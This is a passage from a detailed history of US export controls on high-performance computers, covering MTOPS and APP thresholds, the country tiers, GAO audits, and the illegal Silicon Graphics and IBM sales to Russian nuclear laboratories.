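Many specialists still doubted that clusters could replace supercomputers. In October 1997 the large American computer makers met officials from the National Security Agency, Livermore and other government bodies. Most participants saw a fundamental difference between a parallel machine that one company had designed, with matching software, and a collection of commodity processors on a network. They thought a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large cluster, and that the best computers would be about ten times faster by then. The government's computing experts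 largely agreed with the companies, which had a commercial reason to favor their own products.

GAO reported in December 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee had found this in May 1999, and Livermore had confirmed it in February 2000. President Clinton had raised the licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS only in August 2000. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

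The administration had set the new threshold just above 26,000 MTOPS, the rating of an eight-processor computer that it expected to be widely available in early 2001. Its reports to Congress described clusters but did not mention that they already exceeded the limit. The Livermore analysis that GAO quoted warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security" and argued that it was inconsistent to control single machines at levels that clusters had passed. That argument supported raising the limit as much as finding a better control.

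GAO's comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 probably overstates the gap. GAO cautioned that multiplying one computer's MTOPS by the number of processors in a cluster is wrong because it ignores the time needed to distribute tasks and exchange results. If the 70,000 was calculated that way, the 1995 estimate of a quarter to a half would make the cluster equivalent to a single machine of 17,500 to 35,000 MTOPS, a range that spans the threshold. Networks had improved since 1995, so the upper part of that range is more likely. Livermore estimated that commercial clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best integrated parallel computers.

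Money was no longer much of an obstacle, since Livermore estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. Basic knowledge wasn't much of an obstacle either. Universities around the world taught parallel programming, and Los Alamos officials said that China and India had people who could build clusters. The Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India had a cluster. Another Indian facility advertised its own cluster design while the facility was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

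The Los Alamos officials stressed that running a cluster was harder than building one. A weapons laboratory has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data among the computers, their disks and an archive. Manufacturers of integrated machines supply software that does this automatically. Without it, staff must do the work by hand. Livermore thought this might be less of a problem for India and China than for the United States, because they had plenty of skilled people at low wages.

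Some programs could not run on clusters at any practical speed. Members of Commerce's advisory committee and a Pentagon official mentioned problems that programmers cannot divide into parallel parts, and battlefield uses that need an answer quickly. A limit on individual machines could still work for those. The administration's August 2000 report acknowledged that a small number of applications still needed traditional computers but did not name them, so nobody outside the government could judge whether nuclear weapons simulation was among them. Avalon's location at Los Alamos, and American research on linked systems for maintaining the nuclear stockpile, suggest that much of this simulation did not need traditional computers.

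### Twelve alternatives

GAO collected 12 ideas from laboratories, officials and computer companies for repairing or replacing the system. It did not test whether any would work, and it found that no other agency had fully tested them.

| Idea | How it would work | Main objection or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | License machines with, say, eight or more | No more accurate than MTOPS, and experts disagree on what a processor is |
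| Measure power use | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Equally fast machines can get different ratings |
| Use a benchmark | Time a standard program such as Linpack | The operating system affects the result, and makers can design for the test |
| Follow sales | Free a product for export after enough domestic sales | Sales data may be unreliable and have no link to security |
| Follow the Top 500 | License machines fast enough for a public list of the world's 500 fastest | GAO recorded none |
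| Tag and monitor | Attach a device that reports to the United States | The buyer must cooperate and could tamper with it |
| Rate attainable performance | Rate each machine at its largest possible configuration | Buyers can still cluster machines or fit newer chips |
| Match the clusters | Raise the limit to 50,000–70,000 MTOPS | Critics saw no consistent way to choose the level |
| Control software | Lock military programs to approved machines | Owners already guard sensitive programs, and others are freely available |
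| Control networks | License switches and interface cards | Factories around the world make them cheaply |
| Control bandwidth | License machines with very fast links between processor and memory | The Pentagon was still studying the idea |
| Prepare countermeasures | Plan for adversaries that have fast computers | A study that Congress had ordered did not have to cover unlicensed computers |

Rating a machine at its highest attainable configuration, which Stanford researchers had proposed in 1998, was the most practical answer to upgrades. GAO gave the example of a computer sold with one of its four processor slots filled. Under the existing system it would probably need no licence, but under the proposal its rating would count all four processors. The hypothetical machine with 13 of its 16 slots filled would rate 2,425 MTOPS instead of 1,975. The change would also affect customers who never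 meant to fill the slots, and it would not address clusters.

Controls on network hardware targeted clusters directly, but they failed because foreign suppliers also sold the equipment. The controls could work only if all the equipment came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce the same rules. Industry representatives thought only some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled, because it was proprietary and its users needed the maker's support.

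Officials said remote monitoring could not show what a computer was calculating, even if the buyer accepted a tag and did not tamper with it.

GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to compare the options. Commerce and the Pentagon replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but neither supplied evidence of a review on that scale when GAO asked for it.

### Adjusted peak performance

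The replacement took another five years. In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments tested high-performance computers and reviewed the government's needs. An advisory committee of industry and government representatives developed a new formula. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. The formula took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006.

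The formula, adjusted peak performance (APP), includes only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter divides the number of such operations per clock cycle by the length of the cycle, which gives the peak rate *R*. The total is then:

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ

The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, as the classic Cray supercomputers did. The higher weight requires at least two vector units and eight vector registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. The video instructions in ordinary chips do not qualify. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion operations a second.

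The new licence threshold was 0.75 WT, equivalent to a peak of 2.5 teraflops for a non-vector machine (0.75 ÷ 0.3) and 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine (0.75 ÷ 0.9). The Bureau of Industry and Security based the weights on test results and on how vector and other machines performed over a range of applications. It called the 0.3 weight for non-vector machines a rough approximation, because their efficiency varied widely.

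The old measure, CTP, and the new one, APP, could rank computers differently. To convert the lesser limits elsewhere in the regulations, the bureau found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit and calculated its APP. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT in one rule, while a limit more than twice as high, 28,000 MTOPS, became only 0.002 WT in another.

APP is much simpler than CTP, and exporters can usually calculate it from published specifications, but it has the same basic limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls APP a "not to exceed" value that does not account for memory or for moving data in and out, and acknowledges that better software can double a program's speed. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is with shorter numbers. Since October 2023 the AI chip rules have used a different measure, total processing performance (TPP).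 Exporters still rate a machine as shipped, even if the maker can later make it faster for a fee.

The treatment of linked machines is the most striking part of the formula. Exporters add up all the processors in a machine if specially designed hardware connects them. If the connection is a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, they count only the fastest single node, meaning one of the separate computers on the network. The bureau's guide works through real machines, and its processor speeds give the following comparison:

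| Machine | Processors | Peak (teraflops) | APP (WT) | Over 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, vector | 16 | 0.29 | 0.26 | No |
| IBM BlueGene/L, special network | 1,024 | 2.9 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Cray XT3, special network | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Ethernet cluster, 256 nodes of 4 processors | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.006 | No |
| SGI Altix 4700, 20 nodes of 512 processors | 10,240 | 65.5 | 0.98 | Yes |

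The Cray XT3 and the Ethernet cluster use AMD Opteron processors of the same speed and have the same peak performance, but their ratings differ by a factor of 256. The Cray would be much faster on a problem that needs constant communication between processors, though the two might perform about equally on a thousand independent runs.

The rating of the Altix, from Silicon Graphics, depended heavily on where its special network ended. That network connected processors within each node, while standard links connected the nodes, so the machine's rating was that of one node. With 384 processors in each node, the rating would have been 0.74 WT, so a machine with 7,680 processors and a peak of 49 teraflops would have been below the limit.

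The government made this concession deliberately. It had accepted that it could not control clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers, which McLoughlin and Fergusson counted as high-performance computers. It chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of commodity parts were by then on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Controls would remain on vector machines and specially built parallel systems, which few companies made.

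From 2006 the new limit let an American company ship an ordinary parallel computer with a peak of 2.5 teraflops to China without a licence, unless the buyer or its purpose fell under the separate rules on weapons work. That was about two and a half times the minimum that the Cox committee had given for full three-dimensional nuclear modelling. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications for high-performance computers to drop by about 90 per cent, or six fewer over the next six months.

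## Performance thresholds and country tiers, 1988 to 2006

Eight times between 1991 and 2006, the US government raised the speed at which a computer needed an export licence. Exporters could use the rating formulas to calculate a machine's speed, but officials had to decide what speed should require a licence and for which buyers, and they had no published method for doing so until 1995.

### From a list of names to a number

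For its first seven years, the supercomputer arrangement between the United States and Japan had no agreed performance threshold. The two governments listed the ten or so fastest computers by name and coordinated their export. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the US Commerce Department published no rules, but informally told the few American manufacturers which machines counted as supercomputers and what safeguards each sale needed. It began treating new models as supercomputers once they passed 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. Manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary.

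In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. Commerce proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the 1970s Cray-1. In January 1990 it instead proposed three levels, 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with different safeguards depending mainly on the destination country. It delayed a final definition while the agreement with Japan was up for revision. By then several European firms seemed ready to enter the supercomputer business, and the agreement did not bind them.

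In June 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list of names with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS. Each government also had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The US Commerce Department published the definition in February 1992 and sorted countries into five groups, ranging from the two supplier states, which needed no safeguards, to countries such as Iran, which were likely to be refused licences.

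The limit was out of date within about a year. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. A rule meant for a few very large machines had begun to cover ordinary engineering equipment. In September an interdepartmental committee on trade promotion proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but the administration settled on 1,500.

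Accounts differ on who brought the figure down. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to Japan, which refused to go above 1,500 and protested that the Americans had acted alone. Johnston credits lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington. Goodman and colleagues mention neither and say only that negotiations ended in December 1993 short of the administration's goal. All three may be right, but the order of events suggests that Japan mattered most. Commerce changed its own rules only in February 1994, after the talks, and then adopted 1,500 for American exporters too. Because the United States and Japan were the only two suppliers, either could slow the other's relaxation of controls.

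### The gap between two bounds

Further talks with Japan were due in 1995, and early that year the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study, allowing about three months for it. The study derived a range of computer speeds from the policy's three premises, which concerned military need, foreign capability and controllability.

The lower bound of the range is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer, because the buyer's own country makes it or too many are in circulation. The upper bound is the speed needed for important military work that requires more than the lower bound. A threshold between the two can be enforced and denies the buyer computers fast enough for that work. If the lower bound reaches the upper bound, no threshold can do both, and the case for control fails.

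The lower bound was based on how hard computers are to track. A computer is harder to track if it is small, easy to expand, cheap in its basic version, or old enough to have a second-hand market, or if its maker sells through dealers or has sold a great many. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could sell before losing track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Price mattered because many universities and company departments could buy a machine on their own authority if it cost less than about half a million dollars.

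The Challenge series from Silicon Graphics fitted this description well. Several thousand were in use, and dealers had sold many of them. In March 1994 a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. The company believed it knew where nearly all its machines were, but not how many processors each now contained.

The paper assumed that a computer model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped. On that assumption, the lower bound for workable controls was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and was projected to rise to 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The calculation mostly left out clusters because linked workstations did poorly on many problems.

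Two years may have been too long, because workstation makers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in that time. The authors conceded that some models might be uncontrollable after only one year. If so, they expected limits between 5,000 and 7,000 to become increasingly obsolete during 1996, though a limit of 7,000 itself would probably last into early 1997.

For the upper bound, the authors asked engineers for the smallest computer that would do each job and looked up its rating. They added less precise Pentagon data on some 700 applications. A large number needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer affect them. Above the lower bound they found two groups:

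- At 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS were the development of acoustic sensors, the processing of radar images, and infrared tracking from ships.
- At 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS were military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft, and the simulation of nuclear blasts by states that had test data.

The study behind the new limits for Russia and China relied more on radar and sonar applications than on nuclear weapons. It concluded that the computing power needed to design a working bomb was already beyond control, and that basic nuclear applications could no longer justify the regime. Limits might still hinder a state that wanted to develop second-generation weapons or check the ones it had. But the study predicted that most of the demanding uses would come from military operations, such as processing radar signals aboard an aircraft, where there is no room or electrical power for a cluster.

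The paper offered several possible limits and found the strongest case for one of up to 7,000 MTOPS. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 7,000 would put very few additional applications beyond control. It would also bring in little money at first, since manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines at that level worldwide. Raising it to 10,000 would release the sensor and radar work for no compelling reason.

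By the study's forecast, however, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS would last only until some time in 1997, and the lower bound would overtake the second group of applications before 2000. A few applications needed far more computing power, including a planned sonar system that required at least 120,000 MTOPS. The study recommended a review at least once a year, but the government kept the limit at 7,000 for three and a half years.

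### The four tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced the new rules in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They divided the world into four tiers:

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Exporters needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2 included South America, South-East Asia, South Africa and several former Eastern bloc states. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
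- Tier 3 was a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer or the purpose was military or related to weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 MTOPS for anyone.
- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Exports were in effect forbidden.

GAO listed six criteria that officials used to assign a country to a tier: evidence of weapons programmes of concern, membership of nonproliferation and export control agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. These criteria measured how far Washington trusted a government, but not how much a faster computer would help its weapons designers. The Energy Department found in 1998 that this benefit varied a great deal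 within Tier 3. Russia, which had a long test record, and Pakistan, which had not yet tested, had the same two limits.

The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers is hard to reconcile with the study, which put the lower bound at more than twice that. When GAO asked officials how they had chosen the limit, they could neither explain it nor produce any documents. They could reasonably have cited a point made by Goodman and colleagues, that a low threshold can be useful because it makes officials look closely at a sale, even if a determined buyer could get the machine some other way.

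### What GAO found in 1998

The new rules ended most licensing. In fiscal year 1995 exporters filed 459 applications to sell high-performance computers, of which Commerce approved 395 and refused one. In fiscal 1997 they filed 125, of which Commerce approved 42 and refused six. The rest ended without a decision. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole drop in applications. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

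Commerce had refused only one application in fiscal 1995, so the new rules probably did not allow many sales that officials had been blocking, although companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal. More clearly, the government lost the chance to examine sales beforehand and attach conditions.

GAO mainly criticized the evidence. The Stanford study called computers below certain speeds uncontrollable, but it had not calculated what controlling them would cost, and it gave only vague thresholds for the factors it used. It assumed that some machines would reach countries of concern but did not show how many had. It was also supposed to assess how those countries could use fast computers for military purposes, but it described only American uses. The study's principal author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The government made no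 threat assessment of its own before acting.

GAO also concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow American rules, dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries. One German company had sold several machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and a British company had never sold one outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones, and GAO thought the computers that China, India and Russia built were limited.

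The Commerce Department answered that the president had replaced "a relic of the Cold War" with a policy suited to current technology. It argued that computers were changing fast and were widely available, that governments had limited means of controlling them, and that few security applications needed them. It called foreign availability an outdated test in a global market. GAO pointed out that Commerce itself had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls must be set above the level of foreign availability. The Pentagon said the Stanford study had been one of many sources. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named, and the study was the only one they cited consistently in public.

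The two sides were partly arguing about different things. GAO asked whether a Chinese buyer could get a fast computer from a foreign manufacturer, and it had good evidence that this was difficult. The Stanford study focused more on the risk that an American computer would reach the buyer through a dealer or the second-hand market, or be expanded after delivery. GAO also asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had expanded American machines beyond the limits, and they had none. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because exporters' records sometimes listed a reseller as the final user, and officials often did not know where a machine had gone.

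GAO did not propose limits of its own. Its associate director Harold Johnson told senators in September 1998 that the auditors had judged how the government made its decision, not which thresholds were right (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The criticism therefore does not settle whether 7,000 MTOPS was a reasonable number. On the study's figures, it was reasonable for about a year. GAO's point that nobody had worked out how much the change would harm security is much harder to rebut.

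### The sequel and the race upwards

By then the administration had a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer. It used the 1995 method but found that few applications still met all three premises strongly. It also explained more fully why machines escape control. When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the study's release, it highlighted mail-order sales of new and used systems, the growing variety of designs, and how much buyers still depended on manufacturers for support. Two equally fast machines can therefore differ considerably in how easy they are to control, which makes a single speed limit for all designs harder to defend.

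The bureau added that the 1995 study had correctly predicted wide availability of computers above 2,000 MTOPS by 1997. The study had in fact predicted a level of about 7,500 MTOPS, a much harder forecast to meet.

The sequel provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes, and more threshold increases soon followed. The table lists the main changes, dated by announcement or by the rule itself. Before late 1993, ordinary computers had a separate, much lower limit.

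| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1993 | 12.5 MTOPS | Ordinary computers |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
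| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Tier 3 |

The separate limits for military and civilian buyers ended in 2000. In January 2001 President Clinton merged Tiers 1 and 2, after which computers could be exported to most of the world without a licence.

The threshold rose about 970-fold between 1992, when Commerce published the limit of 195 MTOPS, and 2002, when the limit of 190,000 MTOPS took effect. This is equivalent to doubling roughly once a year.

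The civilian limit for Tier 3 less than doubled between January 1996 and July 1999. It then rose more than 15-fold over the next two and a half years, doubling about every seven and a half months. Between 1996 and 2002, the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, compared with 27-fold for civilians, because it started lower and both ended at the same level.

The limits rose largely in response to commercial products. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained one increase by saying that widely available systems had exceeded the 1995 control levels. The August 2000 limit was high enough to clear an eight-processor machine that was about to go on sale. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Intel's Itanium chip reportedly forced the next change. A popular server with 32 of these processors rated 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the limit that the Bush administration chose in January 2002. Officials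 were now following the Stanford method's lower bound and had largely stopped considering the upper one.

The government could hardly have kept the old limits. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many office machines would have needed a licence for export to China under the civilian limit of five years earlier. Supporters of tight controls had a better case against the pace of the later increases in the limits, and against the government's failure to say which military uses the newly decontrolled computers could serve.

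In January 2001, just before he left office, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether because no meaningful standard for them existed. He kept them only because the 1997 notification law required it, and he advised his successor to seek the law's repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected the repeal by 217 votes to 207.

### The last justification

Under the same law, the president had to send Congress a report justifying each new threshold for sensitive countries. The report had to address to what extent foreign countries could supply computers with performance between the old and new limits, all potential militarily significant uses of computers at the new limit, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the 0.75 WT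 threshold did not fully meet any of the three requirements.

Officials had gathered plenty of data on availability but could not show why they had picked 0.75 over the other levels they considered. They relied on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the machines' owners and manufacturers. Commerce replied that the list's organisers could check any entry, that the Pentagon's own tests of comparable machines gave consistent results, and that Japan and the other Wassenaar members had accepted the new level. GAO asked how many listed machines the Pentagon had compared and whether any were in countries of concern, but received no documents in reply.

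The president's report had a larger omission on the second requirement. Since the limit last rose in 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. All but one could now go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions. Officials had also identified 15 types of high-performance system that would no longer need review. The report mentioned neither fact. It gave selected examples of military uses, including nuclear weapons design and simulation, and stated that most of the computers used for such work already fell below both the old limit and the new one.

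If most weapons work ran on computers below the old limit, then raising the limit did little to help foreign weapons programs. But that would also suggest that the old limit had restricted little of the computing such work needed, so the purpose of the remaining control needed explaining. The administration said the control would keep the most advanced and least widely available systems out of reach and so preserve an American lead.

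The Pentagon told GAO that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. It also said that most systems last only three to six years, so many of the machines in question were becoming obsolete. The first point is fair, and Goodman and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 1995. But the administration had neither told Congress that it could not meet the requirement nor asked for a change in the law. GAO also doubted that obsolete computers are harmless, since a machine that the US government no longer wants may still be useful to a weapons programme with nothing better. GAO's 1998 recommendation of a proper threat assessment had still not been carried out.

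The limit kept rising after 2006, but more slowly than in 2000 and 2001. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a higher level in December 2009. The president sent Congress his justification in February 2011, and the American rule followed that June, 18 months after the agreement, according to Visual Compliance (2011), a company that tracks export regulations.

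## Screening buyers and checking machines after delivery

Under the rules of January 1996, a university in China, Russia or another Tier 3 country could buy a 5,000 MTOPS American computer with no government review, but a weapons laboratory there needed a licence for the same model. The Clinton administration left it to exporters to determine which kind of buyer they were selling to.

### How exporters screened buyers

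From January 1996, a company with an order from a Tier 3 country had to take these steps, which GAO described in 1998:

1. Calculate the computer's rating in MTOPS.
2. If the rating was between 2,000 and 7,000, find out who would use the machine and for what, and look for links to armed forces or weapons programmes.
3. Ship under a licence exception if there were no such links, or apply for a licence if there were.
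4. Record the date, the intended use, and the names and addresses of the user and every intermediary, and report unlicensed sales to the Commerce Department each quarter.

Over the next two years, almost 96 per cent of American high-performance computer exports worldwide went out without an individual licence. A separate rule from the first Bush administration required a licence for a computer of any speed if the exporter knew, or Commerce told it, that the machine might serve a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme.

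If a company misjudged its customer, the Bureau of Export Administration could charge it with shipping without a required licence. The bureau could add a second charge if the company "knew or had reason to know" that it needed a licence. The second charge was harder to prove when the buyer had stated a civilian purpose in writing.

Exporters had little official help in identifying buyers of concern. By early June 1997 the Commerce Department had publicly named only two, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997) that publishing a name could expose intelligence sources. Companies could ask his staff about a particular customer, and he had briefed the six or seven American manufacturers on what to look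 for. On 30 June the department published 13 more names, in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Some officials in industry and government still told GAO that companies lacked the information to distinguish civilian from military users in some countries, particularly China.

### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

Russia's two main weapons laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, first tried to buy American computers through the licensing system. In November 1995 Convex, a Hewlett-Packard subsidiary, applied to sell one machine to Chelyabinsk-70 and two to Arzamas-16. IBM then applied to sell Arzamas-16 a computer rated at only 780 MTOPS, which the laboratory could have expanded to 7,000 or more. Convex later dropped two of its applications and redirected the third to an institute in Moscow, but it also proposed to sell Russia a far larger machine, rated at 35,000 MTOPS.

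The Russian atomic energy ministry had said it wanted the computers for environmental modelling. On 9 September 1996, however, the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US energy secretary that the largest one would "confirm the reliability" of the Russian arsenal. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that the Defense and Energy Departments opposed both the Convex and IBM sales, while Commerce took no position, and that Commerce was instructed at a White House meeting in mid-October not to approve them. Commerce then returned the applications.

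By then other American computers had gone to both laboratories. Around 22 September, Silicon Graphics had shipped four Power Challenge servers, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, put their combined power at more than 4,400 MTOPS, while Johnston cites a GAO estimate that they could reach 9,000 or even 14,000 as a cluster.

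Washington learned of the sale from Mikhailov, who announced at a press conference on 13 January 1997 that his ministry had acquired four Silicon Graphics computers and an IBM system. He said the ministry would use them to check the safety and reliability of Russia's weapons without testing. Silicon Graphics had sent memory upgrades to the laboratory about a week before the press conference.

The company said that the buyer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics (the formal name of Chelyabinsk-70), had misled it. According to Silicon Graphics (1997), the institute had declared that it would model radioactive pollution of soil and water, model the atmosphere, and research the safety of nuclear power plants, so the company believed that it needed no licence. It had also checked that the institute was not on the government's list of parties barred from receiving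 exports. A Commerce spokesperson replied that this check was necessary but not sufficient, and that the company should have called if it was unsure. Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, admitted "serious judgmental errors" and said that his company had been naive.

Open sources were enough to identify this buyer. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* points out that the Commerce Department's own 1995 guide to Russian military sites gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. The laboratory's website also described its work on nuclear explosives. The company may have been naive, but it also risked losing the sale if it looked further.

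The case took more than six years to settle. In January 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. It also agreed to a $182,000 civil penalty, which covered other violations too, including unlicensed sales of processors to Israel's defence ministry. The government barred the company from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition that it committed no further violations there.

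### IBM and Arzamas-16

IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, could not claim ignorance, because it knew that Arzamas-16 did research on nuclear explosives. The Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), gives this sequence:

- **Early 1995:** The subsidiary begins negotiating with Jet InfoSystems, a Russian company acting for the laboratory.
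- **February 1996:** IBM applies for the American licence. It also needs a German one, because it plans to ship the computer from Germany.
- **May 1996:** Germany tells IBM that it will not approve the export. At about the same time, the subsidiary opens separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of smaller computers joined by a high-speed switch. It arranges for laboratory staff to see such a network at a Japanese government site.
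- **September 1996:** The subsidiary sells Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million.
- **Early October 1996:** The 16 computers travel by truck from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 without a licence.
- **Mid-October 1996:** Commerce tells IBM that it will not get a licence for the original computer at that time.
- **November 1996:** An employee of the subsidiary helps to install the network. Ofort orders one more computer, for about $600,000.
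- **February 1997:** The extra computer leaves the Netherlands for Arzamas-16, a month after Mikhailov's press conference.

Some sources count 16 IBM computers and others 17 because of the last order. The first 16 had already left when Washington refused the Russians, so that refusal did not lead them to buy those computers illegally, although the story is often told that way. In *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), a Commerce official says that the subsidiary tried to hide the sales after failing to get a licence, which fits the German refusal in May.

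According to court papers, the subsidiary also deceived IBM's headquarters by saying the machines were for oil field research. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong.

On 31 July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum criminal fine, $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales. It also paid a civil penalty of $171,000. Commerce suspended a two-year ban on its exports, and in return the company agreed to avoid military and nuclear customers during that time. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) reports a $40,000 penalty for a Texas company that also supplied the laboratory, sending computers from Germany in 1996.

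The computers stayed in Russia after the fine. Washington asked for their return, but Russian officials said they had acquired them legally and that American negotiators had promised Russia access to supercomputers if it signed the test ban treaty. The Clinton administration denied making that promise. The two governments negotiated for two years. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that in September 1999 they agreed to move the 16 networked machines from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center" in Sarov, the town where Arzamas-16 is located. By then, Russian weapons scientists had had the machines for almost three years.

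### The Sun computer in Changsha

In the main Chinese case, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in 1997 without an export licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research facility of the People's Liberation Army. Diamond's earlier *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* placed the computer in a weapons laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. China returned the computer to the United States in November 1997.

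Hong Kong was an obvious route to mainland China because it was in Tier 2, where the licence threshold was higher. American rules still covered any resale to the mainland, but a manufacturer could act only if it knew about the resale. GAO found that companies often did not know. One sold to foreign dealers who resold to users it could not identify. Another filed statements from its dealers and gave "resale" as the computers' end use. A third required its dealers by contract to name the final customer, so better records were possible.

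Foreign government officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on the resale of computers that had left the United States without a licence.

### The charge of a "dishonor system"

Johnston quotes congressional testimony in which Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project called the new arrangement a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for not looking closely at their customers. Milhollin added that the United States would probably not have known about the Russian sales if Mikhailov had not boasted about them.

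Reinsch rejected the charge in June 1997, telling senators that most of the manufacturers had recognised the Russian laboratories as weapons customers and had applied for licences without needing a published list. IBM's case weakened his evidence, because IBM was one of the companies that had applied, and its subsidiary had supplied the same laboratory anyway.

He also argued that the Russians could have found comparable computing power elsewhere. A senior official had made the same point in the Christian Science Monitor's *Of Supercomputers And National Security*, calling the Silicon Graphics machines "easily available". The state of Russian computing in 1996 suggests otherwise. One Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and Mikhailov said that the new machines were ten times faster than any his country had had before. The argument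 was stronger by April 1998, when Los Alamos built its Avalon cluster.

### Ten days' notice

In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project recommended requiring a licence for every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. In June the House of Representatives voted 332 to 88 to require written government approval. The Senate rejected a similar measure and asked for a GAO study instead. A compromise became part of the defence authorisation act that President Clinton signed on 18 November, although his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had earlier threatened a veto.

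The text, which the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reprints, sets out a short review:

1. The exporter notifies Commerce in writing of a planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
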